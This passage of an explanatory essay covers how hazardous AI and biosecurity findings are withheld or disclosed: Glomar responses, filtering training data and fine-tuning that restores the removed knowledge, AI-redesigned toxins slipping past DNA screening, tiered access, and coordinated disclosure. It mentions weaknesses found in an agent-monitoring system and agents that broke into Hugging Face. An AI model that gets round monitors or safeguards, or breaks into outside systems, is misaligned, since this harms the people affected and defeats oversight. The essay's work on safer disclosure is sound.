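In a field with a 50% chance of going quiet anyway, the same silence would raise the probability of a dangerous finding only to 18%. One team that doesn't publish an AI finding therefore reveals very little. Outsiders can learn much more if several leading laboratories abruptly stop publishing on the same capability. The laboratories can make the gap less obvious by continuing to publish harmless work on related topics.

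### Why denials also inform

A team can also reveal information by how it responds to rumours. Suppose a journalist asks a laboratory whether its model has each of five dangerous capabilities. If the laboratory truthfully denies four and declines to comment on the fifth, the journalist can guess that the model has the fifth. A false denial would hide this for a while, but once people discovered the lie, they would have little reason to believe the laboratory's later denials.

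Confirming or denying a rumour is itself a disclosure. A team should give the same refusal to every question about a rumour, whether the rumour is true or false, and should start doing so before it has a hazardous finding to hide. American agencies call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in a secret attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. Going to court can also confirm a rumour, as the US government found when it sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 over an article about the hydrogen bomb.

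The drawback of this practice is that the team can't calm people by denying a false rumour. Sometimes a correction is worth making anyway, as it was when Fouchier said publicly that his altered flu virus was less dangerous than reports had suggested. But the team should consider a correction as carefully as it would consider publishing a new detail.

The rule also applies to withdrawal notices. From "Withdrawn because the method could help attackers", readers can infer that the method probably works and that an earlier version is worth opening. arXiv requires a specific reason, so it may reject a vague one, and a false one would mislead honest readers. Authors should write privately to the server's staff before submitting a withdrawal form.

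### Keeping public papers out of AI models

AI developers can leave a hazardous paper out of the text they use to train a model. This can keep a chatbot from explaining the paper to people who would never have found it, though it doesn't stop anyone who finds and understands the paper themselves. Developers filter many thousands of documents at once, so they don't have to draw attention to any particular paper.

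In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents that might teach dual-use biology.

The team first searched every document for terms that another AI model had picked out from biology papers. About 8% of the documents in the main training set contained at least two of the terms. The stricter filter removed all such documents throughout training. The other filter used a small classifier to recheck some of them in the last stage of training, so that the team could keep harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

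The team then tested the models on biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

The more important test was whether someone could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen text. Anyone who has a model's weights can do this. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text, and the filtered models still performed far worse than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid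 some of these safeguards, but it did not undo the filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and someone who can run a short attack can probably run a longer one. They thought good training text might be harder to get, because the collection they used was part of a project that cost over $200,000. But the text is much cheaper to collect if the hazardous papers are already public.

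A study of a different kind of model suggests that this matters. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that learns from genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. James Black and colleagues recovered some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on virus sequences, although its predictions were only modestly better than chance on one of their tests.

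*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* offers some support for the results on language models, noting that Anthropic had published similar findings from its own filtering experiments. But the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used small models, relied mostly on multiple-choice questions and covered one area of biology. Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for general behaviour, such as a willingness to produce abuse. It would probably do little about a capability finding that consists of a clever instruction, because the instruction draws on skills that the model needs for ordinary work.

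Filtering can also make a model less useful. According to the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025), EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for its protein model ESM-3. The model stayed useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks, such as predicting how well a virus would thrive. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale said this reduced its scientific value for researchers who study viruses or develop vaccines.

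In early 2026, Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in *Science* a series of "Biosecurity Data Levels" for biological data, which would limit this loss. Most data would stay open, with progressively tighter controls on the small share most likely to give AI models dangerous abilities. The scheme can help most with data that laboratories have not yet released. Careful developers could also use it to decide which public data to leave out, but it could not bind someone who already has a copy.

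Excluding a paper from training data has another limit, because a model can use information it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with an AI model's help, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. A model with a search tool can find such passages itself, so a hazardous paper that is still online can reach users even through a model whose developer left it out of the training data.

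Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when the model processes harmful material, often prevented models from using the supplied passages. However, none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with those passages. A company that hosts a model can also block certain search results and check answers before users see them, but it can't do this for open models that people run themselves.

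O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model with search adds little danger in these cases, because a person could use the same search tool without the model. This is plausible for finding a paper but less so for understanding and applying it, because the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues did far better with AI models than with the internet alone.

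## Deciding what to withhold and who may see it

Authors can rarely recover a paper once it is online, so they need to decide early which parts to withhold and who may still see them. A team led by Microsoft spent about two years deciding this for its Paraphrase Project, in which it found a weakness in the checks that DNA manufacturers use to stop customers from ordering dangerous sequences. By the time the team and a journal agreed on what to restrict, workshop guests, officials, dozens of companies and the readers of a preprint already knew of the weakness.

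### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order screen each request with software that mostly looks for similarity to known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. As he recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast, he asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that the software would no longer recognise it. They tried this on a computer with the toxin ricin. Two large manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, then checked thousands of the redesigned versions, and their software missed them. Nobody made the proteins, so the test couldn't show whether any would be poisonous.

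*The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's website, dates Horvitz and Wittmann's report to 27 October 2023. A small group at the workshop learned of the finding, and the two men also showed their report to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. A biosecurity official at the White House called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computer-security term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

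Horvitz and Wittmann then had to choose whom else to tell. According to Microsoft's feature article *The Paraphrase Project*, the growing team decided that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was close enough to the problem to include. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, said of people already in the room that "there's no point in trying to erect a door behind them." He also saw no reason to tell people outside it.

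Beal's rule applies the too-late argument to one person at a time, which makes the argument more convincing. An expert who could repeat the work in an afternoon gains little from hearing about it. But the rule doesn't establish that the expert is trustworthy, which matters for anything they couldn't have worked out alone.

The enlarged team tested 62 protein toxins, chosen because they were subject to export controls or raised other concerns, and 10 proteins from viruses. It generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand redesigned versions of each protein. It used computer predictions of their shapes to estimate which were more likely to still work, then compared how well screening tools caught them before and after the toolmakers updated their software.

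Wittmann said that before the updates, some tools flagged barely any of the most worrying versions. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported in December 2024 that the updated tools caught 97% of these versions on average. An average tool would still miss about 30 in every 1,000.

Wittmann recalled that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. He probably meant a fix for ricin alone, because Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work on tests and patches. In July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has more than 40 member companies and organisations, about the weakness and where to get the updated software. Wittmann said the original paper took about a month to write. The team then spent one and a half to two years working out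 what it could responsibly publish.

### What the preprint and the final paper revealed

The December 2024 preprint made public the claim, the general design of the study and the 97% figure. *Science* published the final version, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, on 2 October 2025.

Hazardous papers usually lose detail on their way to publication, as the toxin-design paper did, but this one gained some. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said that anyone who compares the two versions will see that "a lot of information got added back in." For example, the final paper's appendix includes the original study of ricin.

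The authors restored these details partly because the journal's peer reviewers asked for sensitive material that the authors had held back. The authors had also adopted a more precise test of what to withhold, asking what someone could do with each item and whether publishing it would add to the risk from what was already available. Alexanian said this comparison let them publish more.

The redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the software had flagged, and the code stayed restricted. The authors thought each might save time for someone who wanted to do harm, although Alexanian was careful not to claim that releasing them would lead to widespread misuse.

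The added detail probably made the paper more persuasive. Alexanian said that scientists she spoke to in January 2025, who had signed voluntary commitments on responsible protein design, found it more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity. Many of those earlier papers contained little data, often because their authors feared creating an information hazard. Authors who withhold all their evidence may fail to persuade the people who could fix the problem.

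### How the access system works

The authors still needed a way for other researchers to obtain the restricted material. They arranged one with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation based in Geneva. It is a form of tiered access, which means sorting material by hazard and releasing each level only to people who meet its conditions. The process has five steps:

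1. The authors sort their data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the complete software.
2. A researcher who wants restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If it refuses, it gives the researcher a list of reasons and an opportunity to respond.
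4. An approved researcher signs an agreement on how they will use the material, including a promise not to pass it on.
5. IBBIS sends the material.

The system's designers borrowed from the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their customers. Alexanian said the committee looks mainly for reasons to exclude someone, and that a person with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should usually be given access.

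IBBIS can declassify material once the risk subsides, and if IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation is to take over. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, modelled on a Stanford study of AI that is funded for as long as the university exists.

Microsoft believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally accept tiered access for an information hazard. In the H5N1 dispute, no agency would take on the job of sending redacted details to people who needed them. The Paraphrase team found an organisation to do that job and paid for it. The team's task was also easier because it could set up the system before publication, without waiting for governments to agree.

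Few research teams could afford to do the same. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, told the National Academies workshop that such schemes will be expensive and that independent academics and small start-ups don't have the money. She wanted governments to help pay for the schemes and journals to align their rules with them.

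NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies the same idea to software, with access depending on how risky each tool is. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, treats it as a complement to the "Biosecurity Data Levels" proposal to restrict data. A shared scheme would spare each team from inventing its own, and a committee that handles many requests would gain experience that a committee for a single paper can't.

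Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many requests the committee has granted or refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the presumption of access works in practice. Forty approvals and two refusals would suggest that the system is a modest obstacle for honest researchers. If only three people had ever applied, the system might be deterring many who would qualify. Publishing yearly totals and the broad reasons for refusals would reveal nothing hazardous.

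The committee is also less independent than it may appear. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* describes IBBIS as a third party that the researchers and the journal enlisted to decide who has a legitimate reason for access. But Alexanian is both IBBIS's technical lead and an author of the paper, and the endowment came from the project. A scientist who suspects that the paper is wrong must therefore request the data from an organisation with a stake in the paper. There is no sign that IBBIS has abused this position, and a one-off endowment gives a funder less influence than yearly grants would. A committee with none of the authors' colleagues on it would still be better placed to handle critics' requests.

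Every approval also adds a holder who could leak the material. In the simple secrecy model with a leak rate of 1% a year for each holder, 50 approved researchers would raise the total rate by 0.5 a year, as much as slow reconstruction adds. In a perpetual programme, the number of holders can only grow, because researchers still know the material after they have finished with it. IBBIS could limit the increase by giving most applicants the lowest tier that meets their needs.

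This system would need some changes for AI capability findings, because an approved researcher could easily remember a short prompt or pass it on. In many cases the holder could keep the prompt, run it on a model that the applicant names, and return only the score. The applicant could then check the finding, or test a defence against it, without receiving the prompt.

### When reviewers disagree

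The Paraphrase team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish, and received contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that people could reproduce the work and build defences. Others thought the information should never be shared because the possible consequences were so severe.

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a co-author, had this experience in mind when he complained that the most cautious reviewers had outsized influence. The procedure alone can give reviewers this influence, even if everyone is reasonable. If the authors keep cutting until every reviewer is satisfied, each reviewer can in effect veto any passage.

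Suppose a single objection is enough to cut a paragraph, and each reviewer has an independent 15% chance of objecting to a certain harmless one. The paragraph survives 44% of the time with five reviewers (0.85^5), but only 14% of the time with twelve. Adding reviewers therefore leads to more cuts of harmless material. If a cut required three objections out of twelve, the paragraph would survive about 74% of the time.

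A higher threshold is risky because the one reviewer who objects may be the only one who understands the danger. Authors could reduce this risk by asking a lone objector to explain in writing what someone could do with the passage that they couldn't do without it. The other reviewers could then vote on the explanation.

But reviewers often can't settle such a dispute with evidence. Diggans pointed out that nobody can responsibly make the redesigned proteins to test whether they would be effective weapons. He wanted a shared vocabulary for information hazards, so that reviewers understand each other, and formal norms for deciding which hazards are significant.

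Nick Sofroniew said that the experts his company, EvolutionaryScale, consulted about its protein model agreed fairly easily. He suggested this was because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. The wording of the question can therefore affect how much reviewers disagree. However, reviewers who are asked only about immediate risks may overlook later ones. A finding that is harmless with current tools may become dangerous when better ones appear, and by then the authors can't take it back.

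The peer reviewers at *Science* asked for more detail, while the most cautious of the earlier advisers had wanted less. People asked to look for hazards tend to find some, and people judging whether the evidence supports a claim want to see that evidence. Authors who consult only one group are likely to get one-sided advice.

### A procedure for settling disputes

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University set out a more formal procedure for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. For each proposed restriction, the lead researcher would convene a committee that includes a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and at least one outside expert in the field. If companies or governments will rely on the study's claims to decide whether to deploy a system, the procedure calls for a standing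 body with recorded minutes.

The committee would fill in and sign a template with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm it would do;
- whether redaction, summary data or controlled access would reduce the risk;
- how much the authors will release, on a four-level scale;
- a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

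Any missing part is a reason to reject the restriction, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to withhold something. The Paraphrase reviewers, by contrast, could get a passage cut by remaining dissatisfied. Navaie's four levels also help describe what the Paraphrase team did at different times.

| Level | What the authors release | Closest stage of the Paraphrase Project |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Code, data and results, to everyone | None |
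| L1 | A public version without the sensitive details, with the reason on record | The preprint and the public part of the *Science* paper |
| L2 | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders on agreed terms | The IBBIS access system |
| L3 | For now, only the existence of a restriction and the reason for it | The confidential work of 2023 and 2024, though the team did not announce it |

A public log would list each restriction, the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering it and the names of the committee members. Anyone could appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision.

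Naming the reviewers should encourage them to think carefully, as Navaie intends. It may also make them more cautious, because everyone will know whom to blame if a paper they approve later helps an attacker, while hardly anyone will blame them if withholding a paragraph delays a vaccine by a year. Publishing the names also lets a thief or a hostile government learn who has seen the withheld details. The public version of the log could list only the reviewers' fields of expertise, with their names available to an auditor, although critics would then find it harder to challenge the committee's independence.

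The log may create an attention hazard, because readers who see that a team has withheld prompts for a certain task have reason to think the prompts work. An entry adds little to that risk once a preprint has announced the finding. If the finding is still secret, the committee could record its decision immediately but publish the entry later, or describe the material only in general terms.

None of the five parts covers what is already public, which a committee needs to know whenever a restriction comes late. Alexanian's comparison would fill this gap by having the committee state, for each item, what a misuser can get today and how much easier the item would make their task. Without that step, reviewers may withhold details that anyone can download, or release something important because the paper's title is well known.

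Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight published papers and got fairly consistent results, but that exercise did not test the committee procedure. It isn't clear how long a committee would take, or how often two committees would reach the same decision about the same paper. A simple way to find out would be to give several committees the same past cases, including some that turned out to be harmless.

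### If others can rebuild the material

The Paraphrase team used freely available tools and reasoned that a well-equipped expert could repeat its experiment within hours. Such tools also do little to prevent misuse. NTI's *Risky Business* says that most users can access powerful biological AI models without encountering any safeguard. Outsiders can often reconstruct withheld details within months, so a critic may reasonably question what a committee, an endowment and several agreements will achieve.

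The critic is mostly right about the code. Withholding it does delay people who can't assemble the tools themselves, but that benefit is probably temporary. The test results are harder to replace because they came from the companies' own screening systems. Someone who rebuilt the code would still not know which designs those systems had missed. Alexanian said the sequences alone might make a misuser's work a bit easier, and adding the results might make it quite a bit easier.

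Even these results become less useful to attackers when the companies update their software. The committee should therefore reconsider each tier separately and release the parts that have become harmless, because a single release date for the whole archive would be too late for some of the material and too early for the rest.

The danger can also grow while the material is restricted. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported that the updated software still worked well against widely used design tools, but they expected it to become less effective as those tools improve. They withheld the new study's supplementary data too, and researchers can request it through IBBIS. At a review date, the committee should therefore be able to tighten a restriction as well as lift it, to the extent that it still controls the material.

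### The botulinum toxin that needed no new antitoxin

Withholding evidence can also make a mistake harder to find. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. They called it type H, and it would have been the first new type in about 40 years. In a standard test, none of the existing antitoxins against types A to G neutralised it. After consulting government agencies, they left the toxin's genetic sequence out of their two papers until a treatment was available. These were the two toxin papers that Smith and Sandbrink cited.

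Other laboratories therefore couldn't compare the sequence with those of known toxins. The sequence was public by the end of 2014 and showed that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling types A and F. In 2015, Susan Maslanka of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and her colleagues reported that the existing antitoxin for type A neutralised the toxin. Until then, doctors and officials had reason to fear for well over a year that it had no treatment.

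The missing sequence doesn't explain the whole delay. A laboratory needs the toxin itself to test an antitoxin, and American law limits who may hold the toxin. But outsiders with the sequence could have noticed the toxin's resemblance to type A and suggested retesting the type A antitoxin. Withholding the sequence was still understandable, because if no antitoxin had worked, publishing it could have helped someone produce a poison that doctors couldn't treat.

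The case is awkward for defenders of restriction because the researchers withheld the sequence based on a claim that the sequence would have helped others check. A committee can guard against this problem by identifying the claim that justifies the restriction and first giving access to an outside group that can test it. For the type H papers, this would have meant sending the sequence and the toxin to one or two independent laboratories before publication and asking them specifically about the antitoxins.

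### Checking a restricted claim

The Paraphrase restriction also depends on the uncertain claim that some of the redesigned proteins would work. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) safely tested part of this claim in *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, using harmless proteins as stand-ins in a laboratory. According to Wittmann and colleagues, the results suggest that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both keeps its function and differs enough from the original to avoid detection by the updated software.

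This is reassuring and shows that outsiders don't always need the hazardous material to check a claim. It is weaker as an independent check because Wittmann co-wrote both the original paper and the laboratory study. Harmless proteins may also respond to redesign differently from toxins.

Where no harmless substitute exists, an independent evaluator can examine the restricted evidence and publish a judgement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI companies, with evaluators working inside a company and having much the same access as its employees. The company could remove narrowly defined sensitive information from their report, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and would have to say whether the cuts affected their conclusions.

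This last requirement would also be useful for papers. A journal could ask a reviewer with full access to state publicly whether the withheld details support the claim and whether the redacted version describes them fairly. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer, but would no longer rely on the authors alone.

Early trials at AI companies show that what outside evaluators can learn depends heavily on their access. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had one person spend three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and that person found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved. Evaluators should state such gaps in access alongside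 their verdict.

How much verification a restriction prevents also depends on how much would have happened without it. Navaie looked for independent checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none. He coded the papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true share could be as high as 28%. Still, the result suggests that outsiders seldom repeat alignment research even when nobody is stopping them. A restricted paper with one funded independent check could therefore be better tested than most open ones.

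### Who gets access

Horvitz reached the first DNA manufacturers through their chief executives, and he had contacts at the White House. A graduate student with the same finding would probably have struggled to get a meeting. The formal system is more open, but a committee can still find it easier to trust an applicant from a famous university than one from an unfamiliar institute.

Some invented numbers show how a small bias can matter. Suppose IBBIS receives 200 requests, of which one is malicious. Of the 199 honest applicants, 169 work at well-known institutions and 30 do not. If the committee wrongly refuses 2% of those at well-known institutions and 20% of the others, it turns away about nine honest people, six of them from outside well-known institutions. It also has some chance of stopping the malicious applicant, but that person may have deliberately acquired a respectable affiliation.

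Honest researchers may also not apply for access because they expect a refusal or can't sign the agreement without their employer's lawyers. Those who don't apply could be the people most needed to develop a defence, such as researchers in countries where the laboratories that order DNA have little money for screening.

Explaining a refusal helps honest applicants correct misunderstandings, but it also shows dishonest applicants what to change next time. The committee can reduce this risk by giving its reasons in general terms and checking new information with someone other than the applicant. For researchers without a known institution, it could accept a reference from a scientist who has worked with them, or let them run an analysis on IBBIS's own computers without receiving a copy of the withheld material.

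Valda Vinson of *Science* suggested to the National Academies workshop that scientists with fewer resources should help design access rules. They would be more likely to notice when a seemingly neutral requirement, such as an institutional email address or a signed form from a biosafety office, excludes people who have done nothing wrong. Designers should consult them before the system opens, because records of refused applications will not include researchers who gave up before finishing the form.

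## Holding back details while defences are built

Computer-security researchers usually withhold the details of a flaw only while someone repairs it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can build a defence, and tells the public later. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser reports it to the browser's maker. They agree to keep the details secret while the company writes and distributes a fix. The researcher then publishes the details so that others can check the fix and learn from the mistake.

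Most embargoes have a time limit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on one of the company's security programmes, gives the industry convention as publishing 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if the software's maker finishes one within the 90 days. The deadline gives slow makers a reason to hurry. OpenAI, by contrast, usually publishes flaws it finds in other people's software only if the maker agrees. This protects users of programs that are hard to fix, but it may let a maker that would rather ignore a flaw keep it quiet for a long time.

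### When a delay helps

Coordinated disclosure helps if a defence is possible, if defenders can put it in place before the secret gets out, and if the finder knows who the defenders are.

A fix protects only those who have installed it. In the slow case of the secrecy model with 12 holders, details have an 84% chance of staying secret for three months, which is long enough to repair many programs. They have a 12% chance of staying secret for three years, and most new vaccines take longer than that.

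Finders also can't warn everyone, because each person they tell makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking a secret in a year, a secret shared with 10 people for three months has about a 2% chance of getting out. The chance rises to 22% with 100 people and 92% with 1,000. Dan Kaminsky could privately warn the main makers of the software affected by the flaw he found, but a researcher who found that chatbots can talk people out of their savings would have to warn everyone who has savings.

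### Whom publication helps more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether AI researchers should copy the disclosure habits of computer security, as both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had done. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", while Aaron Gokaslan, who helped replicate the model, objected that software flaws often stay private for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe compared how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

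Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard it from each other anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately excluded from this reasoning the possibility that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They thought researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a laboratory or years of training. The people who gain most are capable enough to apply a finding but couldn't have made it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on which part of a finding is published. A new insight mostly helps strong teams, code helps less skilled people, and model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

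Knowledge meant for attackers or defenders can also help the other side. For example, the design of a system for detecting fake text may show an attacker how to avoid detection. But not all knowledge is useful to both sides, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

Defenders gain little from a publication if they already know about the problem or would soon have found it. Otherwise, the benefit depends on whether they can understand the finding and how many people will start working on a defence because of it.

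For holding back details to help, an effective defence must also be possible. Changing a few lines of code can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how a system works. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop it, or the attack may be so powerful that no defence can stop it.

The final factor is how hard it is to spread the defence. A company can repair its website for everyone at once. But in 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

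Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, not the other benefits of open science. They also did not say how much weight each factor should get, so two reviewers could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to publish.

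### Why the software model transfers poorly

The table applies these factors to three invented findings.

| Factor | Flaw in a browser | Prompt that makes a chatbot highly persuasive | AI tool that designs more dangerous viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because many people look for flaws | Often, by trying out prompts | A few states might |
| Could they use it? | Yes, if someone publishes attack code | Yes, by copying the prompt | Only with a laboratory and training |
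| Would defenders find it themselves? | Sometimes | Large online platforms probably would | Some specialist laboratories might |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a complete fix | Only partial ones | For some viruses, after months or years |
| Who has to act? | The browser's maker, then its users | AI companies, platforms and the public | DNA manufacturers, health agencies and vaccine makers |

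The browser flaw meets all the conditions for coordinated disclosure. One company can write the fix, and most browsers install updates automatically.

Persuasion exploits ordinary human habits, which nobody can fix with a software update. Shevlane and Dafoe described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit they can't easily give up. Warning the public about fake content may also make people distrust true information.

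Automated detection is a limited defence. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly to help detect such articles. When they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many of those articles. Detecting fake voices on telephone calls could require software to listen to everyone's conversations, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

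The finder of the persuasive prompt should still tell the large platforms and the AI company, which can block the prompt on its own service. But attackers may be able to use the prompt with an open model, so the finder can't expect a date when it becomes safe to publish. Any reason for keeping it private therefore can't depend on a fix being on the way.

Biological findings often have to be divided into parts that are released at different times. Part of the problem in the Paraphrase Project resembled a software flaw, because the makers of DNA-screening software could update their products. But better screening doesn't protect anyone from a virus that already exists. Vaccines take far longer to develop than software updates, and there is still none for HIV. A team might therefore release what it knows about a screening weakness after the update, but restrict its virus designs for much longer.

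### A reporting system for dangerous capabilities

Someone who finds a dangerous AI capability may not know whom to tell. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (June 2024), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues proposed a single office to receive such reports, preferably within the US government. Many of the 66 experts they had interviewed complained that existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague.

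Reports could come from AI developers, the evaluators they hire, government testers and independent researchers. The office would judge how serious each report was and pass it to a working group led by an agency with relevant expertise. For example, the Department of Energy might lead on nuclear weapons. These groups could include AI companies and other organisations able to act, such as DNA manufacturers. The most severe cases would go to the President and the National Security Council.

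The office would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Reports would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods. This rule was mainly meant to protect trade secrets, but it would also make a stolen report less useful for reconstructing the model.

Joe O'Brien and colleagues wanted defenders to have as much time as possible before the public learned of a capability. They suggested deadlines for companies to report to the office, but their main text sets no date for telling the public. Without such a date, little stops an agency from keeping a capability secret after the defence is ready, or when nobody is building one. A review date for each report would reduce this risk without forcing early publication.

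The proposal works only if attackers do not know about the capability or do not have a model with it. Once a researcher has described the capability in an open talk, defenders have time to prepare only while attackers lack such a model. The office would then need to focus on securing the model and estimating when others will have an equivalent.

Two invented scenarios in the proposal show where it would work best. In the first, a company's unreleased model becomes very good at attacking computer systems, and federal agencies use it to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect. In the second, researchers find that a biological tool can help design dangerous viruses. Agencies test the finding, tighten access to the tool and start work on better screening and vaccines. Others might have a similar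 tool within 6 to 12 months, but this scenario does not end with the threat gone.

### What AI companies have adopted

A US executive order of October 2023 required some companies to report dangerous capabilities, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. AI companies have since adopted part of the idea voluntarily.

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, agreed to share information about AI risks. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities of concern, including help with biological weapons and offensive hacking. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

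The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information of the kinds their agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. This suggests that the arrangement works for problems that resemble software flaws, but outsiders can't tell how often a company has warned its rivals about a new dangerous capability. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether or how members enforce it.

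The agreement also leaves out many organisations that would need a warning, including DNA manufacturers, hospitals, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. A graduate student with a dangerous finding still has to choose which company or agency to contact.

Companies may also brief governments. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes these briefings as voluntary and possibly informal, and wants clearer legal protection for companies that give them. It treats incident reporting separately, because companies report incidents to authorities after something has gone wrong. A rule that covers only incidents would therefore not cover a dangerous capability that nobody has misused yet.

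### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. Schneier (2026) reported in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic limited access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. These organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

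*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model built 181 working attacks from flaws in an older version of Firefox. An earlier Anthropic model had built two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic published its test results, an outline of its testing procedure and descriptions of a few repaired flaws. It withheld the model and the details of more than 99% of the flaws it had found, because the software's makers hadn't yet repaired them.

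Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to attack software. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so other developers could reach it without learning any special method from Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had limited time to prepare and Anthropic could not extend it.

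Anthropic published hashes of some of the withheld documents to support claims whose details it couldn't yet disclose. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long document from its hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company already had the document in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the relevant flaw.

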